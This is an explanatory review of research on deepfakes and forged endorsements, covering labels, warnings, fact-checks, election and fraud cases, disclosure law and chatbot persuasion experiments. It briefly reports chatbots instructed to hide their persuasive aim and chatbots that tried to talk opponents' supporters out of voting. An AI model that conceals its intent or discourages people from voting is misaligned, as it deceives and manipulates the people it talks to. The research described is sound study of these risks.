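Advertising researchers have come closer to testing forged celebrities. In Sunway University's *Tricked by Tech*, 142 young Malaysians watched an ordinary tourism advertisement for the Maldives and a version in which AI had replaced the unknown people's faces with those of familiar celebrities. Participants who found the deepfake vivid and trustworthy were more interested in visiting. How realistic or enjoyable it seemed had little influence.

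This is weak evidence that the celebrities helped. The researchers linked participants' opinions of the advertisement to their interest in the destination, but people who already wanted to go to the Maldives may have liked the advertisement more.

*Examining Consumer Appraisals of Deepfake Advertising and Disclosure* (Whittaker, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged high-quality deepfake advertisements much as they judged the originals. Using a deepfake may therefore not harm an advertisement if the technical quality is good. But comparing a fake with its original doesn't show how much the person in the advertisement contributes to sales. Measuring that requires a third version with an unknown person or nobody in it.

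*Your world, Your ads*, a master's thesis (Lazarov, 2026), tested whether deepfake advertisements work better when they match a viewer's stated preferences. Matching had no significant effect on intention to buy, and Lazarov concludes that it is ineffective for unknown brands. This is the same error as in the Utah study, with a much smaller sample of 133 participants. An interval around a difference of zero would have stretched about 0.34 SD in each direction, so the experiment could not rule out an effect larger than the typical celebrity's. Lazarov also found that people who were more aware of deepfakes thought the advertisements looked less realistic, which made them more conscious that the advertisements were fake and less inclined to buy.

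Companies also use AI influencers, invented characters who promote products on social media. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes a study of people's immediate responses to such an endorsement. Those who felt a stronger one-sided bond with the character were more willing to buy the product. This suggests that people can form such a bond with an endorser who does not exist, but it doesn't show that the bond made them more willing to buy.

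### Forged endorsements by known politicians

No researcher appears to have published a finished experiment that randomly assigns people to see a forged endorsement of a candidate by a well-known politician. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) comes close. It used deepfakes of Joe Biden taking positions he had not taken, from the plausible (Americans should wear masks until at least 2023) to the outlandish (the White House should have a more politically correct name). The lead author spoke the lines through a voice-changing app and animated still pictures of Biden to match. The study examined how labels change people's response to such videos and did not test whether Biden's apparent backing made the policies more popular.

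Peloquin-Skulski, Feizi and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effects of Deepfakes on Voting*, describe an experiment that would test endorsements directly, but they do not seem to have published any results. Trump or Biden appears to back a candidate in text, an AI-made image or an AI-made video, with a control group for comparison. Participants then report how they feel about the candidate, whether they would vote for them, and how authentic the image or video seemed. The researchers expect text to have the smallest effect and video the largest, and an endorsement to help when it comes from a member of the participant's own party.

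The text version is the most valuable part of this design, because the mixed results on scandals suggest that the video may work no better than text. The researchers also plan to measure how participants feel about Trump and Biden beforehand. If they asked again afterwards, they could find out whether a forged endorsement reduces participants' goodwill toward the endorser, which the endorsement relies on.

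If the control group learns about the same candidate without an endorser, the experiment would measure the endorsement premium of a forgery, but not the forgery gap, because none of the endorsements is genuine. To measure the gap, the researchers would need a genuine video of a politician endorsing the candidate and a deepfake of the same politician saying the same words.

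## Labels, warnings and fact-checks

Telling people that an item is fake, through a label on it or a later fact-check, usually weakens its effect but often doesn't remove it. General warnings that fakes exist can make people more suspicious beforehand, but they can also reduce belief in genuine videos. Studies of these measures have mostly used policy arguments and faked scandals rather than endorsements.

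### Labels on arguments

A label has little effect when it only tells people who wrote an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. A language model had written every message. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

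Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. It rose about 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval: 2.9 less to 0.8 more). The difference between the AI label and no label was only 0.1 points (−1.7 to 2.0), so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect, even though 94.6% of participants who saw the AI label believed it. Among older people, however, support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

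In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. At least 98% of participants knew they were talking to a chatbot whether or not they saw the label, so it gave them almost no new information.

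Other participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. The shift in their opinions fell to 6.3 points. People did discount the message once they learned something new about its purpose.

Readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it. For example, the argument that colleges should pay student athletes because the athletes earn them money is as strong from a language model as from a professor. But the only evidence a forged endorsement offers is that the endorser backs the candidate. If a label convinces viewers that the endorsement is forged, it removes that evidence, and in the Bayesian model their belief stays where it started. Gallegos and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that labels would fail on forged endorsements.

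False attribution in text is harder to address with labels. Gallegos and colleagues asked for messages that used expert endorsement as well as evidence. Labeling such a message as AI-written does not show whether the cited experts hold the views attributed to them, so an invented quotation could keep most of its influence.

Authorship labels sometimes reduce persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang on texts that corrected health misinformation. An "AI-written" label made the texts less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this effect. This fits the idea that a label matters more when the audience relies on the source.

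### Labels on pictures and videos

Labels have a clearer effect on AI-made pictures, which are often the evidence themselves. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in what the pictures implied by 0.21 SD (95% interval 0.12 to 0.29) and 0.25 SD (0.17 to 0.33). The labels reduced willingness to share the posts by less, 0.15 and 0.11 SD. The comparison group saw the same kind of post without a label, so these figures don't show how much the labeled pictures still influenced people.

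The wording of a label matters too. "AI-generated" describes how a video was made, so a genuine endorsement translated with AI would need the same label as a forgery. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that labels about how content was made and labels about its potential to mislead both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the second kind discouraged sharing more. The most useful label for a forged Taylor Swift endorsement would probably say that she has not endorsed the candidate.

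Advertising experiments also suggest that a bare disclosure is not enough. The first of three studies in *Realistic Portrayals of Untrue Information* (Karpinska-Krakowiak and Eisend, 2024) found that consumers recognised deepfake advertisements as synthetic only when clearly told. A simple notice that the advertisement had been altered did not make the people in it look less realistic. A longer notice, which explained what the alteration meant for the advertisement and the consumer, made people less likely to treat the content as factual, although it looked as realistic as before.

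Whittaker and colleagues found that disclosing the use of a high-quality deepfake in an advertisement could make it more or less effective, depending partly on when viewers saw the disclosure. Any benefit probably doesn't carry over to forged videos, because an advertiser who openly uses a deepfake may seem honest or inventive, while a label on a forgery exposes a lie.

For a label to work, people must also remember it until they vote or buy. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, the experiment with Joe Biden deepfakes, 204 people watched about 50 clips of 2 to 14 seconds, each labeled as real or fake. They later remembered 93.8% of the deepfakes as deepfakes and 84.2% of the real clips as real, so they were more than twice as likely to misremember a real clip as fake than a deepfake as real.

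Participants' opinion of Biden did not change significantly, but every clip had a label, so the experiment can't show whether the labels prevented a change. Participants also took the memory test in the same session, whereas a voter might see a fake weeks before an election.

There is weak evidence from one analysis that people who liked Biden were worse at remembering which clips were fake. The researchers got this result by letting a statistical procedure choose among many possible predictors, which often picks up chance patterns. When they directly compared people with different opinions of Biden, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). If the effect is real, it would be a serious weakness of labels, because admirers are the people most likely to follow an endorser.

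### Fakes that still persuade after a warning

Some people continue to rely on a video after reading that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made videos of a fictional official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. One was real footage of an actor, and the other was a deepfake with another actor's face. In the second of three experiments, 275 Americans watched one of these videos or a control version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

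Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and the rest read no warning. They all then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
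| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29, so the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the effect, though this figure is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

People often used the video as evidence even when they thought it was fake. In the first experiment, 75 people saw the deepfake with a specific warning, and 52 of them thought it was a deepfake. Of these 52, 54% still concluded from its content that Carter was guilty, compared with 12% in the control group. But the 52 seem to include people who answered only "maybe yes", and someone who is unsure whether a confession is fake has some reason to take it into account.

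The fictional setting may also explain part of the result. Carter did not exist, so participants had no real events to judge him against, and some may have treated the confession as a clue in a story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this possibility but found no sign of it in participants' written explanations.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, came closer to testing a trusted endorser, because the person in their deepfake talks about someone else. She says she saw a local politician drive away from a crash that injured a woman. In the second of two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Some participants first read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was therefore likely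 to be false.

The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt by 0.7 SD when the witness was the doctor and by 0.3 SD when she was the woman with convictions, according to a rough calculation from the published test statistics. The doctor's accusation had been more convincing to begin with, so the warning had more to remove, but it removed only about a third of that accusation's effect. If endorsements work the same way, a label would help most against fakes of the most trusted people, but those fakes would still have considerable influence.

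A label may work better on an endorsement. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept relying on the accusation because rejecting it left the crash unexplained, with no other suspect. Rejecting a forged endorsement leaves nothing unexplained, since most celebrities never endorse anyone. Voters may also know a lot about a real endorser, which can make a warning more believable. But participants had to look at the warning for at least five seconds before the video, and a small label in a social media feed is much easier to miss.

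### General warnings and unlabelled fakes

A general warning can be given without identifying the fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, it reduced the deepfake's influence almost as much as the specific warning did. But it lowered the guilt rating after the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, a drop of over a quarter of that video's effect. It did not make people more likely to call the deepfake a deepfake. They seem to have become more cautious about video in general, and Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using such warnings.

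Other general warnings have done less. In the experiment with deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, some participants first read tips on questioning sources and spotting fabricated news. According to Petrova, the tips had almost no measurable effect. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* also found that giving people information about deepfakes, or reminding them to think about accuracy, had only limited and inconsistent benefits.

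Labels on individual items can also affect how people judge other items. According to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), when some false items have a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more believable, even when researchers explain the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the false claims those images illustrated, but also made participants more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with AI-made ones.

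Forgers have no reason to label their work and can often avoid using AI. In the Philippine fact checks, fakes made with simpler tools outnumbered deepfakes by more than two to one. If voters come to expect a label on anything false, a conventionally edited photograph of a celebrity in a campaign shirt could seem more credible because it has no label.

AI labels could put honest campaigns at a disadvantage. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that the labels reduced trust even in headlines that were true or written by people, because readers assumed AI had done all the work. An endorser who used AI only to add subtitles to a genuine statement might face the same suspicion.

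### Fact-checks after the fake

Two experiments on fact-checks produced different results. In Dan's experiment with faked scandals, a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage to the politician and in some cases eliminated it.

In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, published as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), participants answered questions at the start and again two and five days later. Some saw a fact-check immediately after the video. The fact-check made them even less likely to believe the video was real, but according to Petrova it did not repair the politicians' reputations.

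The content of the corrections may explain the difference. Dan's fakes were about misconduct, and someone who learns that the misconduct never happened no longer has a reason to blame the politician. The fact-checks on Pelosi and Buma refuted the statements in the videos point by point, but that does not by itself clear the politicians of having made them.

Belief may also have played a smaller part in the damage to Pelosi and Buma. Viewers already doubted those videos, so there was less belief for a fact-check to remove. The damage may have come from an unpleasant association between the politician and the extreme words, which could persist after people reject the video. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which explanation is right. A direct test would need to pair the same fake with different corrections.

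As with Dan's scandals, a fact-check can settle whether an endorsement really happened, so a correction should fairly easily reverse the candidate's gain from a forged one among people who see the correction and trust its source. The endorser's reputation may be harder to repair. A fan who was angry at Swift for apparently backing Trump could remain a little cooler towards her after learning that the picture was fake.

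Outside an experiment, most people who see a fake may never see the correction. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a forgery changes 1,000 votes and a fact-check reverses 80% of those changes among the people who read it. If 30% of the people whose votes changed read the fact-check, 760 votes stay changed.

### When a genuine endorsement is called fake

As people hear more about forgeries, it may become easier to dismiss something real. Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* summarises five experiments on this effect, known as the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natalia Bueno ran the experiments with over 15,000 Americans in total. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which a politician said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a false statement from the politician calling the story misinformation.

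Falsely calling the story misinformation reduced opposition to the politician when participants had only read about the incident. In one experiment, about 44% opposed the politician when he did not respond, compared with 32% to 34% after he claimed the story was misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. But these claims worked only slightly better than a simple denial, so much of the benefit may come from denying the story, which politicians could do long before deepfakes existed.

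Claims that a video was fake mostly failed in these experiments, but the researchers ran them in 2021 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel returned to the question in early 2024 with a German-language study of 182 people, most of them students. They showed each participant a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology from the politician or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

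Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. They were also more likely to think the video was fake, but that difference statistically accounted for only 0.2 of the 1.2 points. Most of the rest probably arose because an apology confirms the accusation. The earlier video experiments compared lying with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician said nothing. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier ones or show that calling a video fake is better than ignoring it.

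None of these experiments tested whether a candidate's opponents could make voters doubt a genuine endorsement. In the closest study, *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) told some participants that an authentic video of a political speech was misinformation or disinformation. The accusation made the video less credible, an effect that lasted three days, but did not change people's opinions on the policies in the speech. Doubt may weaken an endorsement more than a policy speech, because viewers who doubt that an endorsement is real have no arguments left to consider.

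Famous endorsers have a good defence when someone dismisses their real endorsement as fake, since they can repeat it. In a supplementary test by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, a statement debunking the politician's false claim of misinformation effectively eliminated the benefit of lying. A celebrity can confirm an endorsement within minutes, on an account that millions of people follow.

If real Black voters pose with Trump, or real non-white residents of the Western Cape speak for independence, opponents can claim that AI made them up, and few viewers could check. The ability to invent supporters may therefore harm genuine endorsements from unknown people more than those from celebrities.

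## Recorded uses in elections and fraud

Forged endorsements have appeared in several countries' elections, but the best-known political use of a cloned voice endorsed nobody.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received an automated call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The state's attorney general estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls went out. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had been working for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted ordering them and said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

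Like a forged endorsement, the call relied on Democrats' trust in Biden, but it used that trust to keep them at home. Nobody measured how many stayed home because of it. A large effect seems unlikely, because a governor's genuine recorded voice had no detectable effect on turnout or vote choice in the Texas trial. But staying home takes less effort than voting, so people may be easier to persuade to do it. Biden, who was not on the ballot, won easily with write-in votes.

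The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller's number, not for cloning the voice. The number shown belonged to the family of a former state party chair. The phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million to settle its own case. In June 2025, however, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His defence had argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not approved it.

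The calls also prompted the FCC to rule soon afterwards that a cloned voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so a robocaller needs the recipient's consent to use one. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, describes this as a ban on AI-generated voices in robocalls.

### Forged endorsements in other countries

In South Africa in 2024, a daughter of former president Jacob Zuma posted a deepfake in which Donald Trump urged people to vote for her father's new party, uMkhonto weSizwe (MK).

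In India, deepfake videos showed the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The videos ended with the slogan and symbol of the opposition Congress party. Reuters found that the two videos had more than half a million views. Both actors reported them to the police.

In Indonesia, a senior politician in the Golkar party posted a video of Suharto, the former dictator who died in 2008, asking people to vote for Golkar's candidates. The politician said openly that he had used AI, and the video drew millions of views.

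In the Indian clips, the actors appeared to criticize Modi as well as endorse Congress, so even a careful experiment with the clips could not show how much the endorsement added to the criticism. The Suharto video gave voters no new evidence about his opinions, since voters already knew he was dead and had backed Golkar in life. At most, it could remind his admirers of that connection. The Taiwanese video of a candidate's former rival is a clearer example of a forged endorsement because it appeared to tell voters something new.

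In South Africa and Indonesia, people with close ties to the party that stood to gain posted the fakes under their own names. They evidently did not expect voters to punish the party much for it.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

The best count of AI-made political advertisements comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks election advertising in the United States. Its staff look for AI disclaimers, follow news reports and watch for AI-made visuals in the advertisements they already track, according to the group's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). They use spending estimates for each advertisement from AdImpact, an advertising data firm.

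| Count published in | Advertisements found | Estimated spending | Share with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | not given |
| September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 73% |

The last row covers spending through 11 October and comes from Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), with details from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). The project had found less than $50,000 in such spending for the whole 2024 cycle. After election day, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a higher total and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

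The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with October's 81%. For the share to rise that much, Republicans would have had to release about 200 more AI-made advertisements in under four weeks while Democrats released none. The later figure may therefore be a share of spending, or come from a list compiled differently.

These totals cover the cost of showing each advertisement, even if AI made only one scene in it, and they include obvious fantasy, so none of them measures spending on deception. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes one advertisement featuring a Tooth Fairy who can no longer afford to pay children in New York. The sums are also small by the standards of American campaigns. Advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October, more than three times the October total for AI-made advertisements over the entire cycle.

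The totals don't separate endorsements from attacks, but nearly all the published examples are attacks. A Republican group ran deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor, Stacy Garrity, showed an artificial Josh Shapiro, her opponent, appearing to admit that he favoured data centres after they gave him $5 million. The campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, made the Democrat James Talarico appear to deface a Bible with crayon. Another group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six advertisements mocking Talarico within several days, according to PolitiFact. The complaints that Solender reports also came from the targets of attacks, including Ossoff, who said the advertisement should "come down immediately".

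### Endorsements meant to hurt

Some of these attacks fake support from someone the audience dislikes. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* describes an advertisement in the race for governor of Maine that showed a Republican holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. The project described it during the primary season, when the most likely audience was other Republicans. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* on Republican advertisements that placed opponents beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In Michigan, a group called Front Line Action made a fake family photograph of the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed with Hasan Piker, a left-wing podcaster.

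The theory of endorsements as evidence explains why this could work. Suppose an endorser backs 40% of the candidates who would suit you and 80% of those who would not. If you initially thought there was a 50% chance that a candidate would suit you, the endorsement should lower it to 33%. The attacker also does not need to protect the endorser's reputation, since it does not harm the attacker if Republicans think less of Obama after seeing the Maine advertisement.

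People also readily believe a hostile endorsement when it fits what they already suspect, but for the same reason it may change few minds. Cohen's experiment with welfare policies suggests that backing from the other party can lower support, but it does not show by how much.

In September, the 69% of advertisements without a disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending. A disclaimer may also fail to prevent a false impression. The Michigan advertisement carried written and spoken notices that AI had made all or part of it, but viewers couldn't learn from them whether El-Sayed and Piker had ever posed together.

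### Whether the advertisements worked

The Republicans who paid for most of these advertisements did badly in the election. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists believe campaigns are still learning how to use AI. Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won the Texas Senate race, although the Democratic side accounted for only 27% of spending on it in the two weeks to 11 October.

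Talarico's win shows that AI-made attacks do not reliably decide elections, but the attacks may still have reduced his margin. The election results also reflect everything else that influenced voters that autumn, so they do not isolate the effect of the advertisements.

The same reasoning, judging by results alone, would lead to the opposite conclusion in the 2024 cases: that forged endorsements work and attack fakes fail. Congress and Golkar both won more seats than at the previous election, but they were large parties with many other reasons to gain. MK took over 14% of the vote in its first election, but its leader was a former president.

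### Whether deception costs a party support

Large majorities of voters object to deceptive AI in campaigns. Greenwood cites a survey of likely voters in which 95% called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected even to a campaign using AI to imitate its own candidate's voice.

*Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports one representative survey and two experiments with 7,635 Americans in total. Participants objected much more to deception than to uses such as drafting campaign messages. Learning that a party had used AI deceptively increased their support for stopping the development of AI, but did not substantially reduce how favourably they viewed the party.

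If that is right, a party gets whatever benefit a fake brings, while much of the harm falls on AI developers and honest campaigns. Strong party loyalty probably limits the penalty, since few partisans will abandon their side over one tactic. The penalty could be larger in a primary, where voters can punish a candidate without helping the other party. It could also be larger for a forged endorsement than for deception in general, because the endorser may object publicly and has fans who will take their side. Swift objected publicly to Trump's fake images, although nobody has measured whether this lost him votes.

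### Celebrity likenesses in fraud

Forged endorsements are an established method of investment fraud. Criminals fake a celebrity's recommendation of a trading scheme, collect the contact details of people who respond, and then press them to deposit money.

Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including $5.7 billion to investment scams and $2.95 billion to impostors. These categories don't show whether a scam used a celebrity or a deepfake. An unknown part of the investment and impostor losses involved forged endorsements, and only some of those forgeries needed AI.

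Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre warned in March 2024 about fake news articles and deepfake videos in which public figures seemed to promote online trading platforms. Australians had made about 400 reports of such platforms in the previous year, with losses of more than 8 million Australian dollars. One man lost $80,000 after he saw a deepfake interview with Elon Musk and registered his details. The national figures cover fake articles as well as deepfakes, so they don't show what share involved AI.

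Celebrity scams also worked before deepfakes. Martin Lewis, a British consumer finance journalist, sued Facebook in 2018 over scam advertisements that used his name and photograph. Deepfakes of him have since appeared in similar scams. If criminals have merely replaced photographs with videos, the losses caused by AI could be much smaller than the total losses from scams that use it.

Using leaked records, the *Guardian* reported in 2025 that a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, had taken about $35 million from some 6,000 people. Many of them first saw deepfakes or invented news stories featuring celebrities such as Lewis, and staff then spent weeks or months on the phone winning their confidence. Because the callers did much of the persuading, the full $35 million cannot be attributed to the celebrities' apparent support, and a political fake with no caller behind it might not work as well.

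A fake endorsement can also succeed more easily in fraud than in an election. A scheme that takes thousands of dollars from each victim can profit even if almost everyone ignores the fake, while a campaign gains only one vote from each person it persuades.

### Disclosure and impersonation rules

No federal law in the United States specifically regulates AI-generated political advertisements. Solender counts four states that prohibit certain uses of deepfakes in these advertisements and 27 more that require some form of disclosure. Georgia has neither kind of law, so the group that made the Ossoff deepfakes did not have to label them. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork of state laws for the many advertisements without disclosure. The Constitution's protection of free speech also limits what states can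 ban. A federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes for that reason in August 2025.

An older federal law forbids candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also forbids anyone from raising money by falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party. The Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 that both bans apply regardless of the technology used. U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the Senate in July, would add an explicit mention of AI-made content to the law.

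This law is poorly suited to forged endorsements. Its ban on speaking for an opponent does not cover a fake endorsement from Taylor Swift, who is neither a candidate nor a party, or from an invented supporter.

Consumers have more protection against false endorsements than voters do. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned businesses from using fake consumer or celebrity testimonials, including those by people who do not exist. Many states also let people sue a company that uses their name or likeness without permission to sell something. These rules help against an identifiable seller but do much less against a criminal in another country who uses a false name.

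Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter requirements for obvious satire and art. The duty does not apply to personal, non-professional use, so a campaign has to disclose a deepfake but a private supporter may not have to.

The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video that resembles *existing* people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely seem authentic. A forged endorsement from a real politician clearly meets this definition, but one from an invented neighbour may not, unless something else in the picture is real. Under a separate rule for text, publishers must disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign could therefore publish an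 invented quotation without an AI label if a member of staff approved it first, although other laws, such as defamation law, might still apply.

Since October 2025, separate EU rules have also required each political advertisement to carry a label and name its sponsor. Google and Meta responded by no longer running political advertisements in the EU. A forger there would now have to rely more on ordinary posts, which cost less than advertisements but spread less predictably.

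### Fakes that nobody records

Wesleyan's count is an underestimate, because its staff find obvious deepfakes more easily than subtle uses of AI. Any such list is more likely to miss convincing fakes than obvious ones. The count also covers only paid advertisements, so it would miss posts like the fake Swift images, which Trump shared for free, or a video that spreads through private messages.

Forged endorsements are probably harder to find than attacks, because the target of an attack has good reason to complain and journalists report the complaint. The candidate who gains from a forged endorsement has no reason to draw attention to it, and the supposed endorser may never see it or may not exist. The small number of endorsements recorded in the midterms is therefore only weak evidence that they were rare.

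Counts of recorded cases can also make the danger look greater than it was. Reporters look for uses of AI and treat striking examples as news, so a fake that hardly anyone saw can reach millions of people through stories warning about it. View counts are a poor measure of influence too, since many viewers may have watched the fake to laugh at it or check it.

Even a better record of cases would not show how many people changed their minds, because it would lack data on comparable voters who did not see the fake. Researchers could make that comparison by working with campaigns that already use openly artificial endorsers and randomly choosing which districts see them, as the Texas researchers did with Perry's calls. They could not ethically do the same with a deceptive forgery during a real election, so evidence on the most harmful cases will have to come mainly from experiments in which participants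 learn the truth before they vote.

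## Tests of how well AI models persuade

Researchers have run very large experiments on whether AI models can change people's minds. In nearly all of them, a chatbot openly argues for a position and the researchers measure how much the other person's opinion changes. These experiments are strong evidence that chatbots can persuade with arguments, but much weaker evidence about forged endorsements, because the chatbot speaks as itself and the researchers do not vary who appears to agree with it.

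### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report experiments they ran before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant explained their views on a topic they cared about, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

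*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, talking with the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The table shows how many percentage points each candidate gained in stated vote choice when participants talked with that candidate's chatbot instead of the opponent's.

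| Election | Candidate | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

These figures compare two chatbots that argued for opposing candidates, so the effect of one chatbot alone is smaller. The chatbot supporting Harris raised the share of American participants who intended to vote for her by 2.1 points, and the one supporting Trump raised his share by 1.4 points. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, perhaps because most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris.

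The American chatbots also tried to talk the other side's supporters out of voting, for example by arguing that one vote would not change the result, but had no detectable effect. Harris supporters' stated likelihood of voting changed by 0.4 points after they talked with the pro-Trump chatbot (−0.4 to 1.2), and Trump supporters' by 0.2 points after the pro-Harris one (−0.7 to 1.2). The forged Biden call in New Hampshire had the same aim, but its recipients heard what sounded like their own president, while these participants talked with a chatbot that supported the opposing candidate.

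### Persuasion without facts

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots not to use facts. In Canada, support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after conversations with the ordinary chatbot and by 2.5 points after those with the one that avoided facts. For Carney and both Polish candidates, the researchers found no significant difference in vote choice between the two versions.

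In the Poilievre experiment, the less persuasive chatbot's instructions banned reasoning and counterevidence as well as facts, and encouraged analogies and metaphors instead. The chatbot would probably have avoided endorsements too, since "this union supports Poilievre" is itself a specific fact. The experiment did not compare facts with endorsements, so its result is not evidence that facts persuade and endorsements do not.

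### Facts compared with signs of support

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults. In each conversation, one of 19 models tried to persuade a participant of one of 707 policy positions.

The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Some participants instead read a 200-word message, which moved them 6.1 points when written by GPT-4o and 6.9 points when written by GPT-4.5. A forged endorsement is more like the message than the conversation, because a picture or a recording cannot answer objections. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

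The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions on how to persuade. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, the best result of the eight. Two well-known techniques, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out the person's views before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

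The instruction closest to an endorsement was to show that other people agreed, especially people who were important or similar to the participant. Its estimated effect was at most about 9.7 points, the effect of the second-best instruction. Models were therefore less persuasive when they focused on signs of support than when they focused on facts.

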